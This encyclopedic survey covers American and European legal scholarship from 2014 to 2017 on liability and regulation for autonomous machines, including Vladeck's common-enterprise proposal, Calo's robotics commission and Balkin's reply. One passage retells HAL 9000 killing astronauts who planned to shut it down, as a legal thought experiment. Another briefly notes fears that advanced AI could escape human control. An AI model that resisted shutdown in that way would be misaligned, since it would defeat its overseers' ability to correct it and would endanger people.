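# Legal scholarship on regulating artificial intelligence, 2014 to 2017

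## The law and the legal literature on AI in 2014

Between 2014 and 2017, a small group of legal scholars, most of them American, studied how the law should deal with machines that act without a person directing each step. They asked who should pay when such a machine hurts someone, and whether artificial intelligence (AI) needs its own regulator. At the time, Google was testing driverless cars on public roads, but nobody could buy one, and courts had hardly begun to consider AI.

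Most of the discussion is in five works. David Vladeck's *Machines Without Principals* (2014) considers accidents involving driverless cars. Later that year, Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, published *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission*. Matthew Scherer, a practising attorney, designed a regulatory scheme for AI in general in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016). Andrew Tutt's *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) takes its title from the Food and Drug Administration, the US agency that decides which medicines may be sold. The fifth work is a political text, the European Parliament's 2017 resolution on civil law rules for robots.

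| Date | Author | Form | Main proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | Vladeck | Article, *Washington Law Review* | The companies that build a driverless car share the cost of an accident nobody can explain |
| September 2014 | Calo | Report, Brookings Institution | A small federal body of robotics experts to advise the rest of government |
| Spring 2016 (draft May 2015) | Scherer | Article, *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology* | Voluntary safety certification in return for limited liability |
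| 2017 | Tutt | Article, *Administrative Law Review* | A federal agency able to require approval of some algorithms before sale |
| February 2017 | European Parliament | Resolution | A request for EU liability rules for robots, and for study of a legal status for the most advanced ones |

### What a law-review article can do

Vladeck, Scherer and Tutt all published in law reviews, the journals where American legal academics publish most of their arguments. According to Waubonsee Library's *Paralegal* guide, law students usually edit these journals with faculty members, and the articles often deal with new or emerging areas of law. The articles are long, and Scherer's has nearly fifty pages and well over a hundred footnotes. A typical article identifies a gap in the law, reviews the existing rules that might fill it, and then proposes a new rule or institution.

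A proposal in a law-review article can persuade a court but never binds it. Stern and Robinson (2004), in *When and How to Use Secondary Sources and Persuasive Authority*, a guide for law students, distinguish primary sources, which state the law (constitutions, statutes, court decisions, agency regulations), from secondary sources, which analyse it and include law-review articles. Secondary sources are most likely to persuade a judge when there is little other authority. Stern and Robinson's example is Warren and Brandeis's "The Right to Privacy", which courts take seriously on constitutional privacy because it was the first substantial analysis of the subject. The LSU Law Library notes that secondary sources may help a court fashion a new rule where no primary authority governs a dispute, which was nearly the situation for AI in 2014.

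The rule that makes sellers pay for injuries from defective products is the usual example of scholarship becoming law. Abraham writes in *Prosser's The Fall of the Citadel* that William Prosser, a torts scholar, had argued for the rule since 1941 and that courts suddenly began to adopt it in the early 1960s. Prosser was also the principal author of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American tort law. According to Justia's *The Expansion of Tort Liability in the United States*, most states had adopted the Restatement's product rule or a similar one by the mid-1970s. How much Prosser contributed to this is debatable. Pushaw reports that various commentators think the standard history overrates a few scholars and neglects practising lawyers and wider political and economic movements.

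Legislatures can move faster. Elizabeth Warren, then a Harvard law professor, proposed a consumer finance agency in a 2007 article for the journal *Democracy*, and a law establishing one was enacted in July 2010, according to Harvard Magazine's *The debate over Elizabeth Warren as new consumer finance agency's head* (2010). In a law review article, *Making Credit Safer*, Bar-Gill and Warren (2008) pointed out that government inspects toasters and infant car seats for safety but leaves mortgages and credit cards largely alone, and they urged the creation of a new federal regulator. Tutt also argues by analogy from an established regulator to a missing one. But a financial crisis came between Warren's first article and the statute, so it would be rash to credit the articles alone.

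The US Supreme Court has cited law reviews more often in recent years, although judges have mocked them. In 2011 Chief Justice John Roberts joked that a typical article concerned Kant's influence on the rules of evidence in eighteenth-century Bulgaria. Newton, in *An unexpected shift to the right*, found that 34% of the Court's opinions between October 2013 and June 2024 cited at least one law-review article, up from about 20% in 2001 to 2011. Burnworth (2026), in *The U.S. Supreme Court's Increasing Use of Legal Scholarship*, used a different count and found a lower average, 17.3% for 2005 to 2023, but the same upward trend. Schwartz and Petherbridge, who covered 61 years of decisions in *An Empirical Assessment of the Supreme Court's Use of Legal Scholarship*, concluded that the Court uses scholarship disproportionately in important or difficult cases. These citations don't prove influence,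 since a judge may cite an article to support a view already formed, as SCOTUSblog has observed. The counts also leave out state courts, which make most American tort law, the law under which people who have been harmed can sue for compensation.

### Who can regulate, and when

A proposal for new law may be addressed to a legislature, an agency or a court. A legislature passes statutes. An agency is a specialist body that a legislature sets up for a particular field, with power to write detailed rules and often to inspect or license. A court decides disputes, and in tort law judges also make many of the rules, case by case. Scherer's article compares the three at length.

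A state legislature could cap the weight and speed of delivery robots, wheeled machines that carry parcels along the pavement. An agency could require premarket approval, testing each model and barring its sale until it passed. Both are ex ante regulation, meaning rules that apply before any harm occurs. A court normally acts ex post, after a robot has run into someone and that person has sued.

A licence does not compensate the person with the broken leg. Kaminski, in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), says that this is typically true of risk regulation, the mostly ex ante approach on which later AI laws have converged. An award of damages does compensate the injured person, and a maker who expects to pay for broken legs also has a reason to fit better brakes. But that incentive depends on someone being able to win the case and collect the money.

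### A delivery robot breaks a pedestrian's leg

Suppose a courier company runs the robot, a robotics firm built and sold it, and a software firm wrote the program that steers it. The robot hits a pedestrian and breaks her leg. Her medical bills, lost wages and pain come to $100,000.

A person harmed by a robot cannot sue it, because it has no legal personhood, the status that lets an entity such as a company own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. She has to sue a person or a company instead. Vladeck quotes a federal appeals court's remark that "robots cannot be sued", from a 1984 case about a defective robotic pitching machine.

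Her oldest option is negligence, which is liability for failing to take reasonable care. She must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, that it breached the duty, that the breach caused her injury, and that the injury is of a kind the law recognises. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* sets out much the same test. She might prove that the courier company's staff knew the brakes were worn and sent the robot out anyway, or that the robotics firm's engineers skipped a test that any competent firm would have run. If she can prove neither, she loses, no matter how badly the robot behaved. This is a problem when a machine acts on what it has learned, because the robot may do something nobody involved foresaw even if they were all careful.

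Under strict liability, the defendant pays for harm it caused whether or not it was careful. In product cases, the Congressional Research Service explains, the victim generally has to prove that the defendant was a commercial seller of such products and sold this one, that the product was already defective when sold, that she suffered an injury, and that the defect caused it. One common justification is that a business can often bear the loss, or insure against it, more easily than the victim can. The pedestrian can use this rule against the robotics firm, but she still has to prove negligence against the courier company because it bought the robot and never sold it.

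Liability therefore now depends on whether the product was defective, not on whether the manufacturer was careless. A defect is easy to identify when a robot has a cracked axle, but harder when the alleged defect is in the design, because every robot of that model left the factory exactly as its engineers intended. Abraham remarks that Prosser never confronted this problem, and courts still use more than one test. Under the *consumer expectations* test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. The *risk-utility* test is more demanding for the victim, who must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger at a cost proportionate to the harm avoided.

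Vladeck applies both tests to a driverless car that hits a pedestrian, and the same figures can be used for a robot. If the industry standard requires a robot to avoid anything it detects 12 feet away, and it hits a pedestrian its sensors could have detected at 15 feet, she probably wins under either test. If the standard is instead 15 feet and the sensors do not detect her until she is 12 feet away, most robots on the market, perhaps all of them, would have hit her too. Under the consumer expectations test, her case then depends on what a jury thinks people expect of robots, and advertising about their safety might help her. Under the risk-utility test, she has to prove that a better robot was feasible at a reasonable price, which in practice means hiring engineers to testify to that.

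The pedestrian would find it harder to sue the software firm. Vladeck notes that courts had generally treated computer code as a service, so disputes over bad software were usually contract claims between the buyer and the supplier, and the pedestrian has no contract with anyone. The courts' approach was beginning to change by 2014, as people injured in Toyota cars that accelerated on their own sued over allegedly defective software. In any case, the pedestrian can sue the robotics firm and leave that firm to recover the money from its supplier.

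If the pedestrian wins $100,000 against both companies, the jury might assign 20% of the responsibility to the courier company and 80% to the robotics firm. If each owes only its own share, she must collect $20,000 from the courier company and $80,000 from the robotics firm. Under joint and several liability, she can recover the full $100,000 from either. If the courier company pays it all, it can then recover $80,000 from the robotics firm through a claim called contribution. The rule matters most when one defendant cannot pay. If the robotics firm is bankrupt, she gets only $20,000 under separate shares. Under joint and several liability she gets the full sum, and the courier company bears the loss. This is hard on a solvent defendant with a small share of the blame, and many American states have restricted the rule.

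Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay for the harm it caused. Suppose the robotics firm has $10,000 and no insurance, and the pedestrian has nobody else to sue. Even if she wins on every point, $90,000 of her damages will go unpaid. Liability also deters the firm less, because it loses the same $10,000 whether its robot breaks one leg or injures fifty people. The prospect of damages therefore gives it no financial reason to spend money on preventing the larger accident. Joint and several liability does not help if every defendant is judgment-proof.

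### Where things stood

In 2014, very little law had been written with AI in mind. Four states (Nevada, California, Florida and Michigan) and the District of Columbia had approved driverless cars for their roads, and a few states had passed laws on drones. Scherer found very few other statutes or regulations that addressed the particular problems of AI, and almost no courts that had standards for deciding who is legally responsible for the harm it causes.

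Courts had experience with automated machines and treated them as tools. Patients had sued repeatedly over the da Vinci surgical robot, but Vladeck observed that nobody claimed the robot itself was liable. In two cases, from 2009 and 2011, the judges ruled for the manufacturer without a trial. Pilots remain responsible for watching other traffic while the autopilot flies the plane. Vladeck saw no need to change the rules for such machines, because people had designed the machines' decisions or could take over the controls. The doubt concerned machines whose decisions people would not have designed and whose controls they could not take over.

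Academics were beginning to meet and publish on the subject. We Robot, a yearly conference on robotics law and policy, had started at the University of Miami in 2012, and scholars brought drafts there for criticism. The Washington Law Review (2014) published a symposium issue called "Artificial Intelligence and the Law" in March. Gallagher Law Library's *UW journals publishing new scholarship* (2014) lists the issue's five main articles, and Vladeck's is the only one whose title mentions liability. Two of the others, on automated scoring of people and on policing with big data, belong to a larger legal literature from the same years on discrimination, privacy and secret algorithms.

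Scherer nevertheless wrote that the prospect of regulating AI had met with "radio silence" from legal scholars. This was a little unfair, since Scherer acknowledged in footnotes that work on robots was further along, and Vladeck could draw on a book by Ugo Pagallo about the law of robots, several student articles on driverless-car accidents, and a 1992 article by Lawrence Solum on legal personhood for AI. Most of that work concerned particular machines or who should be responsible for them. Scherer could find nothing on which part of government should regulate AI in general. Arbel, Tokson and Lin were still making a similar complaint in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), where they wrote that legal scholarship had so far offered little on regulating AI as a technology, as opposed to its particular uses.

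A different group worried in 2014 that AI far more capable than any then existing could escape human control, with catastrophic results. This concern came to be called long-term safety. Few of the group were lawyers, and many worked at small institutes such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed, and the newly founded Future of Life Institute. Vladeck and Scherer both cite Bostrom, and Scherer opens with Elon Musk's remark of October 2014 that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat" and might need regulatory oversight.

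## Vladeck and others on who pays when an autonomous machine does harm

Vladeck distinguishes machines that people control from machines that make their own decisions. He considers surgical robots and autopilots tools because people remain in charge of them. A fully autonomous machine collects and analyses information itself, then acts on it, often in situations its makers did not anticipate. His main example is a driverless car whose passenger takes no part in the driving. Such a car raises the problem of who should pay for harm if its programming leaves open what it will do in some situations, even if it is neither conscious nor cleverer than a person.

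Vladeck introduces the problem through HAL 9000, the computer that runs the spaceship in Stanley Kubrick's 1968 film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Two astronauts agree to shut HAL down if it proves unreliable. HAL reads their lips, kills one of them and turns off the life support of three hibernating crew members. Vladeck asks what would happen if Dave, the survivor, came home and demanded compensation for the four deaths. If the killings resulted from a flaw in HAL's design, manufacture or programming, existing law would make HAL's creators pay. But he also considers the case in which the engineers had built in a rule against harming people, and HAL's conduct was an unforeseen result of teaching a machine to think.

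Vladeck then turns to agency law, which makes one party (the principal) answer for another who acts on its behalf (the agent). A bakery pays if its driver hits a parked car while making deliveries, but generally not if the driver has taken the van to the beach. Vladeck suggests that HAL defied its instructions so completely that it may no longer have been anyone's agent. The essay's title, *Machines Without Principals*, refers to this idea.

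The comparison is less helpful than it looks, because product liability does not depend on whether a product was acting as its manufacturer's agent. Someone whose kettle explodes has to show that the kettle was defective. The difference with a driverless car is that the defect may be harder to prove, and most of the essay is about that difficulty.

### Crashes with a cause and crashes without one

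Vladeck thinks ordinary product liability law can handle most crashes. Suppose a radar sensor failed just before a driverless car hit a pedestrian. Engineers can test the sensor against the manufacturer's specification, and if it falls short, the pedestrian can sue over a manufacturing defect. Design claims are harder to win, as the example of the robots with 12-foot and 15-foot sensors showed, but courts have tried them for decades. A manufacturer may also be liable for failing to teach buyers how to use the car, which matters if the car sometimes returns control to the person inside.

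A victim can sometimes win without identifying the defect. Under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* (Latin for "the thing speaks for itself"), a jury may infer a defect when an accident is of a kind that defects ordinarily cause. Vladeck's example is sudden acceleration in Toyota cars. Engineers could not identify a specific defect, but Toyota had received more than 60,000 complaints that had much in common. The company paid $1.3 billion to settle owners' claims for the lost value of their cars. After an Oklahoma jury awarded $3 million over one crash, Toyota also moved to settle about 400 injury cases.

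A crash that happens only once shows no such pattern. Vladeck imagines a car programmed to avoid hitting people no matter what. A pedestrian runs in front of it. The car could brake as hard as possible or swerve into a brick wall, which its passengers would probably survive. Instead it brakes gently and hits her. Nothing on the car is broken, so she can't point to a faulty part. Consumers have no settled expectations about such an unusual situation. She would need expensive experts to show that a better design was feasible, and the jury might still think gentle braking was sensible because it protected the passengers and the car behind. The inference that helped the Toyota drivers probably wouldn't help her either, because this was not an ordinary failure.

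The pedestrian's lawyer might reply that a car which disobeys its instructions has departed from its intended design, which is how American law defines a manufacturing defect. Vladeck dismisses this claim because the mechanical parts worked. Hubbard (2014), in *Sophisticated Robots*, gives better reasons for doubting it. A software plan is less exact than a blueprint that calls for four bolts of a particular size, and a coding error affects every car that runs the code, whereas a manufacturing defect affects only particular cars. Hubbard would therefore treat coding errors as design defects, which are harder for the pedestrian to prove.

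Vladeck concedes that crashes nobody can explain may prove to be "the null set", because driverless cars monitor their own parts and keep records, and other cars nearby may have useful data too. He still thinks it fair to assume that a few will happen if driverless cars become common.

### The common enterprise

For these few crashes, Vladeck wants a form of strict liability that goes further than the product rule. The pedestrian would not have to prove a defect, only that the car injured her and that nobody could reasonably trace the accident to the car's design or manufacture. He calls this "court-compelled insurance". Outside product cases, strict liability is usually justified by the unusual danger of an activity such as blasting. Vladeck cannot rely on that reason because he expects driverless cars to be safer than the cars they replace.

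He gives four other reasons. It is unfair to leave a loss with someone who did nothing to cause it. The companies that make the car can absorb the cost or spread it across buyers through the price. Nobody has to pay lawyers and experts to search for a fault they will not find. And companies can plan around a predictable rule, which may encourage innovation more than an uncertain one. The fairness argument does not fit his own example well, because the pedestrian is a "daredevil" who runs into traffic. It works better for someone crossing with the light.

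Suppose a driverless car slows down but fails to stop, and hits a woman who is crossing with the light. Her injuries cost her $500,000. A carmaker assembled the car, a second company made its sensors, and a third wrote the driving software. Investigators find that every part meets its specification, and they cannot reproduce the failure.

Under existing law, an injured person would seek compensation from the carmaker. Vladeck sees two objections to making the carmaker pay alone. First, other companies may have made the sensors and software, which are the parts most likely to fail without leaving a trace. The carmaker could not recover anything from those companies, because it would have to prove that their parts were defective. Second, he thinks that suppliers who never share the cost have less reason to improve their products.

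Vladeck's solution adapts the doctrine of common enterprise, which the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, uses against groups of related companies that commit fraud. Courts look at whether the companies share owners, offices, officers or bank accounts, and if they are really one business, each is liable for what the others did. Vladeck would change the doctrine in two ways, both of which he acknowledges are large. The companies behind a driverless car would need to share only the aim of designing and building it, and they could be liable even if none of them had done anything wrong.

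Under this rule the carmaker, the sensor company and the software company are jointly and severally liable to the woman on the crossing, so she can collect the whole $500,000 from any of them. Vladeck gives no formula for dividing the damages among the companies, but if they split them equally, each pays about $167,000. If the sensor company is bankrupt, the other two pay $250,000 each and she still receives the full amount.

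The effect on safety is mixed. All three companies gain if there are fewer crashes, but none of them gets the full benefit of its own improvements. Suppose the sensor company could prevent one such crash by spending $200,000. The improvement is worth making because it avoids a $500,000 loss, but the sensor company saves only its $167,000 share, so it is better off doing nothing. The companies could correct this by contract, for example if the carmaker agreed to pay for better sensors, but this would be difficult when nobody knows which part is failing.

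A more serious difficulty is deciding which crashes count as unexplained. The woman has a reason to say that hers does, because then she need not prove a defect. The companies will look for an explanation that clears them, perhaps something she did. Both sides may hire the engineers whom Vladeck hoped to keep out of court, even if only to show that they can't explain the crash. He does not say who has to prove that a crash is inexplicable, or how long anyone has to look for an explanation.

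Vladeck also considers making the car itself a legal person, an idea he credits to Solum's 1992 article. The car would hold its own insurance policy, and the manufacturer, suppliers and buyer might share the premiums. If the policy lapsed, a switch would disable the car. An injured person would sue the car, and its insurer would pay. Vladeck thinks this may be fairer because the owner would help fund the compensation. Insurers would presumably charge more for models that crash more often. But a car has no assets apart from its policy. If the victim's losses are $500,000 and the policy is limited to $300,000, she loses $200,000 unless she can sue somebody else as well. A law requiring the owner or manufacturer to carry the same insurance would protect her equally well without making the car a person.

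### The same crash under other rules

Hubbard, a torts professor at the University of South Carolina, thought none of this was necessary. In his view, a plaintiff who cannot prove that a defect caused the injury should lose, as such plaintiffs have for centuries. Unless a judge let the jury infer a defect from the circumstances, the woman on the crossing would get nothing, and she or her own insurers would bear the $500,000 loss.

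Hubbard accepts that some injured people will go uncompensated, because he sees this as part of a sensible balance between safety and innovation. A seller is liable when it leaves out a precaution that would have cost less than the injuries it would have prevented. Suppose a better sensor would add $100 to the price of each of 10,000 cars, or $1 million in all. If it would prevent three injuries of $500,000 each, leaving it out makes the design defective. If it would prevent only one, the design is acceptable and the injured person bears the loss. Strict liability would make the manufacturer pay in both cases, but a rational manufacturer would still leave out the sensor in the second, because paying the one claim is cheaper.

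This reasoning depends on courts being able to find out what went wrong. When they can't, a manufacturer escapes paying for crashes that an inexpensive precaution might have prevented, and it has little reason to build a car whose failures outsiders can diagnose. Hubbard thought robotic cars would make the causes of crashes easier to establish. Event data recorders already helped courts reconstruct ordinary crashes, and he expected a robotic car's memory to provide even more information. But he acknowledged that cars that learn from experience and communicate with each other might create "virtually insurmountable" problems of proof.

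Hubbard argued that supporters of strict liability had not worked out which accidents it would cover. If it covered every accident involving a driverless car, manufacturers would have to pay for accidents caused by bad weather or other people's driving. If the aim was to spread losses, he preferred no-fault car insurance, under which an injured person claims from an insurer without proving that anyone did wrong. Vladeck's rule covers far fewer accidents than the proposals Hubbard had in mind, but it still needs a test for which accidents count as unexplained.

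Other scholars worried about manufacturers rather than victims. Marchant and Lindor (2012) thought liability could hold back driverless cars even if the cars reduced accidents. Hubbard answered that technologies from lifts to surgical robots had survived many lawsuits, and that a car that is safer overall should still be made as safe as is reasonable.

Ryan Abbott (2018) points out in *The Reasonable Computer*, which he was drafting in 2016, that the law judges a human driver by negligence but treats a driverless car as a product, to which strict liability applies. The same accident can therefore cost more when a computer causes it, which discourages companies from replacing drivers even when doing so would save lives. Abbott would let a manufacturer escape strict liability by proving that its computer is, more likely than not, safer on average than a person. The manufacturer would still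 pay if the court found the computer's act careless by the standard of a reasonable person.

An example shows why Abbott thinks that getting more computer drivers on the road matters more than making them safer. A human driver causes one death per 100 million miles and a computer causes one per billion. If each drives 10 billion miles, the human causes 100 deaths and the computer 10, for a total of 110. Making the computer ten times safer reduces the total to 101, while replacing the human with a second computer of the original kind reduces it to 20. On these figures, slightly weakening the incentive to improve the computer is worthwhile if it puts more computers on the road. The argument assumes that liability slows adoption, which the example does not establish.

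In the crash on the crossing, a careful human driver would have stopped, so under Abbott's test the car's act was negligent and the woman recovers her $500,000 from the manufacturer. She doesn't have to explain the software, because the test depends on what the car did, not on how its makers designed it. Surprisingly, a rule meant to be easier on manufacturers gives her more than the product rule would. But the manufacturer must prove that the car is safer than a person, and in this case it would do better not to offer that proof and to let her try to prove a defect. Abbott overlooks this because he assumes that strict liability is always easier for the victim. That is doubtful for design defects, since in many states the victim needs expert evidence of a better design.

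Abbott's test is harsher on the injured person when a human driver could not have stopped. Vladeck describes a 1957 Louisiana case, *Arnold v. Reuther*, in which a driver hit a woman who was hurrying across a New Orleans street. The court excused the driver because a human being "is not a mechanical robot" and needs a fraction of a second to react. If a driverless car hit someone in the same way, Abbott's test would at first excuse its manufacturer too, even if the car could easily have stopped.

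Abbott would eventually close this gap by raising the standard. Once computers are safer than people and practical to use, courts would compare everyone with a reasonable computer. If a child runs into the road 150 feet ahead of a car travelling at 40 miles an hour, and a self-driving car would have stopped in 100 feet, a human driver who hits the child would be liable, however quickly he reacted. Under that standard, Mr Reuther might well lose today. People could still drive, but they would drive at their own risk.

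Proving average safety is another weak point in Abbott's proposal. He admits that manufacturers would have a reason to exaggerate it, and he relies on plaintiffs to challenge their claims. If a manufacturer predicted one death every 200 million miles and its cars caused one every 50 million, strict liability would return. He also accepts that a car could be safer overall but worse in some respect. In his example, the cars are unusually likely to hit white cars, and the owner of a white car would still have to prove negligence.

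Mark Geistfeld, a professor at New York University, wanted to make liability predictable. NYU Law's account of his work describes a concern that unknowable legal and insurance costs could make driverless cars more expensive. In *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles*, Geistfeld (2017) ties the manufacturer's duty to how well the driving system performs in tests before sale and to what the manufacturer tells buyers about the remaining risk. Federal regulations would set the requirements. A manufacturer that broke them would be negligent for that reason alone, and it could also be liable for designing a car that protected its buyers at the expense of bystanders.

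If the car on the crossing had passed its tests and its manufacturer had disclosed the remaining risk, the design would satisfy Geistfeld's standard. The woman would have to show that this particular car had malfunctioned. The investigators found no malfunction, so she would probably get nothing from the manufacturer. Manufacturers have a strong reason to reach the required level of safety before they sell a car, but a weaker reason to exceed it. Disclosure is much fairer to the buyer, who chose the car and can insure against the risk, than to a pedestrian who has not read it. The scheme also needs federal performance standards, which did not exist when Geistfeld wrote.

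In *The Liability Problem for Autonomous Artificial Agents*, Asaro (2016) focuses more on why all such rules might fail. His paper, funded by the Future of Life Institute, identifies two difficulties that are manageable separately but serious together. A system that keeps learning after its sale may behave in ways its designers could not foresee. The system is also not a legal person that can be held responsible for the harm it causes, and often no human user can be held responsible in its place. Someone who hits another person with a hammer is responsible for the injury, but when a driverless car injures someone, there may be no one in that position.

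Asaro thinks joint and several liability works when one defendant is rich. A carmaker that expects to pay the other defendants' shares will stop customers from modifying its products, and this will hurt hobbyists and open-source developers, who could not pay large damages. Strict liability would get the woman on the crossing her $500,000 from whichever company the law named, but he expects it to slow useful technology and leave the field to large companies with high profits. He lists self-driving cars among the cases where it might work anyway. He adds that insurers can spread losses only if they can estimate the risk, and that some catastrophic risks may be unmanageable under any of these schemes.

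Asaro proposes rethinking agency and responsibility but says it is not yet clear how this would work, so he gives courts no rule for deciding cases. Huberman (2021), in *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, tried to supply one by returning to Vladeck's agency problem. He would treat the machine as an agent without making it a legal person, so that whoever puts it to work pays for its wrongful acts, as an employer pays for an employee's. If a taxi company had sent out the car on the crossing, the company would owe the $500,000.

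### Verdicts, settlements and crash figures

The largest early test in court involved a car with a human driver. In 2019 a man in Key Largo, Florida, was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, when he dropped his phone and reached for it. His car ran through a junction, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside a parked vehicle, and badly injuring her boyfriend. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible, on claims of defective design and failure to warn, and the driver responsible for the rest. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensatory damages was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

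The victims won under existing doctrine, as Hubbard would have predicted, but the case also shows a limit to his optimism about data. Tesla had said it could not find some of the car's crash records, and an expert working for the victims recovered them. People with a smaller claim could hardly have afforded such an expert.

Two California juries cleared Tesla in other Autopilot cases in 2023, and in 2024 the company settled with the family of Walter Huang, an Apple engineer who died when his car hit a highway barrier. These cases differ from the kind Vladeck had in mind because Autopilot requires the driver to pay attention, and the lawyers could argue about whether the driver had.

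In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, while an employee on board was supposed to be watching the road. Federal investigators found that the software had detected her more than five seconds before the impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a driverless robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. A review that Cruise commissioned found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. Uber settled with Herzberg's relatives within weeks, and press reports put the Cruise settlement at between $8 million and $12 million.

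Investigators found a cause in both crashes, which supports Vladeck's guess that unexplained crashes would be rare. Casey (2019), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, likewise called demands to overturn ordinary liability unnecessary. He wanted courts to simplify the finding of fault by letting "the robot speak for itself".

Courts have not needed a new doctrine in these cases, but this gives Hubbard only limited support, because the robotaxi companies settled and a settlement decides no point of law. A company may also pay to avoid a trial whatever the law says, as Vladeck suspected Toyota had. One lawsuit might have tested something like Abbott's approach. Huberman cites a press report from January 2018 about a motorcyclist who accused a robot-driven vehicle of "negligent driving", as though the car were a careless person. General Motors, whose car it was, settled that case too.

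Deciding which company should pay has also turned out to be simpler than Vladeck expected. Waymo, the former Google project, develops its own driving system and runs its own taxi service, so a pedestrian hit by one of its cars has an obvious defendant with plenty of money. Vladeck's shared liability and Huberman's rule that whoever deploys the machine is liable would both make Waymo responsible. Shared liability would matter more to someone hit by a privately owned car with parts from several small suppliers.

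Waymo's safety record is most relevant to Abbott's proposal. In the company's published comparisons with human drivers, its cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes over the same distance. A manufacturer with figures like these could probably meet Abbott's requirement to prove that its computer is safer than a person. But Waymo achieved this record and opened a taxi service to the public without the lighter liability that Abbott thought would speed up adoption. It might have grown faster with lighter liability, but the figures show that ordinary product liability did not keep a safer technology off the road.

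Hubbard expected people with minor injuries to be worse off in one respect. Someone with a $10,000 injury can sue a careless driver cheaply, because jurors know what careless driving looks like. Claiming that the software was defective requires experts, who may cost more than $10,000, so that person may never sue. Verdicts and well-publicised settlements mostly concern deaths and severe injuries, so they cannot show how often this happens.

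## Calo's proposal for a Federal Robotics Commission

Experts who can explain a machine's software are expensive, and Ryan Calo thought the US government had too few of them. He proposed a small Federal Robotics Commission that would build expertise in robots and advise the rest of government about them. The case for it rests on the claim that robots differ from older machines in ways that matter to the law. Calo developed this claim in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015), which people were already debating in 2014.

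Cyberlaw is the legal scholarship on the Internet that American academics began developing in the mid-1990s. Calo thought its main disputes came from a few "essential qualities" that set the Internet apart from telephones and unconnected computers. One is that the Internet connects people cheaply over any distance. A California company could therefore be sued in Pennsylvania because people there could use its website, and judges had to decide when that was fair. By the same reasoning, lawyers who identified the essential qualities of robots early enough would know which disputes to expect.

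### Embodiment, emergence and social valence

Calo names three such qualities. *Embodiment* means that a robot runs on software and data, as a computer does, but can also do physical harm. American law is lenient about software that only destroys information. *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission* (2014) gives the example of a word processor that freezes and loses an important document. The writer cannot sue the software company, because tort law usually does not compensate purely financial losses, a rule called the economic loss doctrine. The doctrine does not protect a company whose software breaks someone's leg. Likewise, a federal statute protects Facebook from liability for much of what its users post, but Calo doubts that it would protect a shop selling drone apps if one of those apps hurt somebody.

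*Emergence* means that a robot does useful things its operators could not have anticipated. Amazon bought Kiva Systems because Kiva's software organises warehouses in ways a person would not. But blame in criminal and tort law depends partly on what people intended or could foresee. The artist Darius Kazemi wrote a program that buys random things on Amazon. If it bought something illegal where he lived, he would escape prosecution under many statutes, because they require intent. Calo feared that robots would leave "victims without perpetrators". People may use robots too much if they never pay for the harm the robots do, or not use them at all if they fear unlimited liability.

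*Social valence* is people's tendency to react to a robot as though a person were present. Soldiers have reportedly risked their lives to save military robots. Calo also imagines someone who attacks a humanoid robot and injures a bystander by mistake. Under the doctrine of transferred intent, a person who aims a blow at one victim and hits another is generally liable as if he had meant to hit the second. Courts would not ordinarily extend this doctrine to a vandal who was attacking a wall, but Calo suggests that extending it to someone attacking a humanoid robot might serve the purposes of criminal and tort law.

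Calo's argument doesn't depend on very capable machines. Unlike Vladeck, who began with HAL, Calo promises readers no references to HAL. He expected robots to improve gradually but still disrupt the law a great deal, and in 2017 he wrote that AI posed no threat to humanity's existence in the foreseeable future. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon took the opposite position in the 1960s, writing that computers would eventually do almost everything people can without making society or economic theory look very different.

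### Balkin's reply

Jack Balkin, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, called Calo's account "just terrific" but rejected its method. In *The Path of Robotics Law* (2015), he argues that a technology has no essential qualities for the law to respond to, because what seems important about it depends on how people use it, and they keep finding new uses. Thirty years earlier, people might have thought the essential quality of a mobile phone was that it could make calls away from home. In 1991 they might have thought the Internet was essentially anonymous and beyond the reach of national borders. By 1999 it was clear that governments could control some of its traffic and users were less anonymous than they had supposed. Calo had more than twenty years of hindsight when he described the Internet's qualities, but he had no such hindsight about robots.

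Balkin then takes the three qualities in turn, starting with embodiment. Computers have always had bodies, he says, and a dropped laptop can break a toe. The new element is that a machine's programming can cause physical, financial or emotional harm as it interacts with its surroundings. Lawyers notice the physical harm because judges and Congress had already limited liability for many of the other kinds. Those limits were part of American law in 2015, and a court or legislature could change them. Some of Calo's examples of emergence, such as automated share trading, threaten no physical injury, though a market collapse could still be a catastrophe.

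For the same reason, Balkin does not distinguish sharply between robots and AI agents, which are programs that act without a body. A smart home may lock the doors, order groceries and read out appointments. People also become attached to machines that only talk, as in the 2013 film *Her*, whose hero falls in love with an operating system.

Balkin accepts that emergence is a problem for the law, but he thinks clever algorithms are only part of the cause. One company may build a robot's hardware and another its operating system, while strangers write its apps and a remote server changes its instructions. This is a harder case than Vladeck's driverless car, because a court could at least list the companies that built the car. The lawyer Lawrence Lessig had written that "code is law", since software can control what people do. Balkin answers that "code is lawless" when nobody can predict or restrain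 what it will do. He also expects people to be opportunistic, claiming the credit and the patent when a robot invents something and blaming its unpredictability when it injures someone.

Balkin proposes the "substitution effect" in place of social valence. People let a machine stand in for a person or an animal, but only for certain purposes, much as they use margarine in place of butter. They may do this without thinking, as when a patient blames a surgical robot for a botched operation, or deliberately, as when a government might prefer robot soldiers because they have no families and do not come home in body bags.

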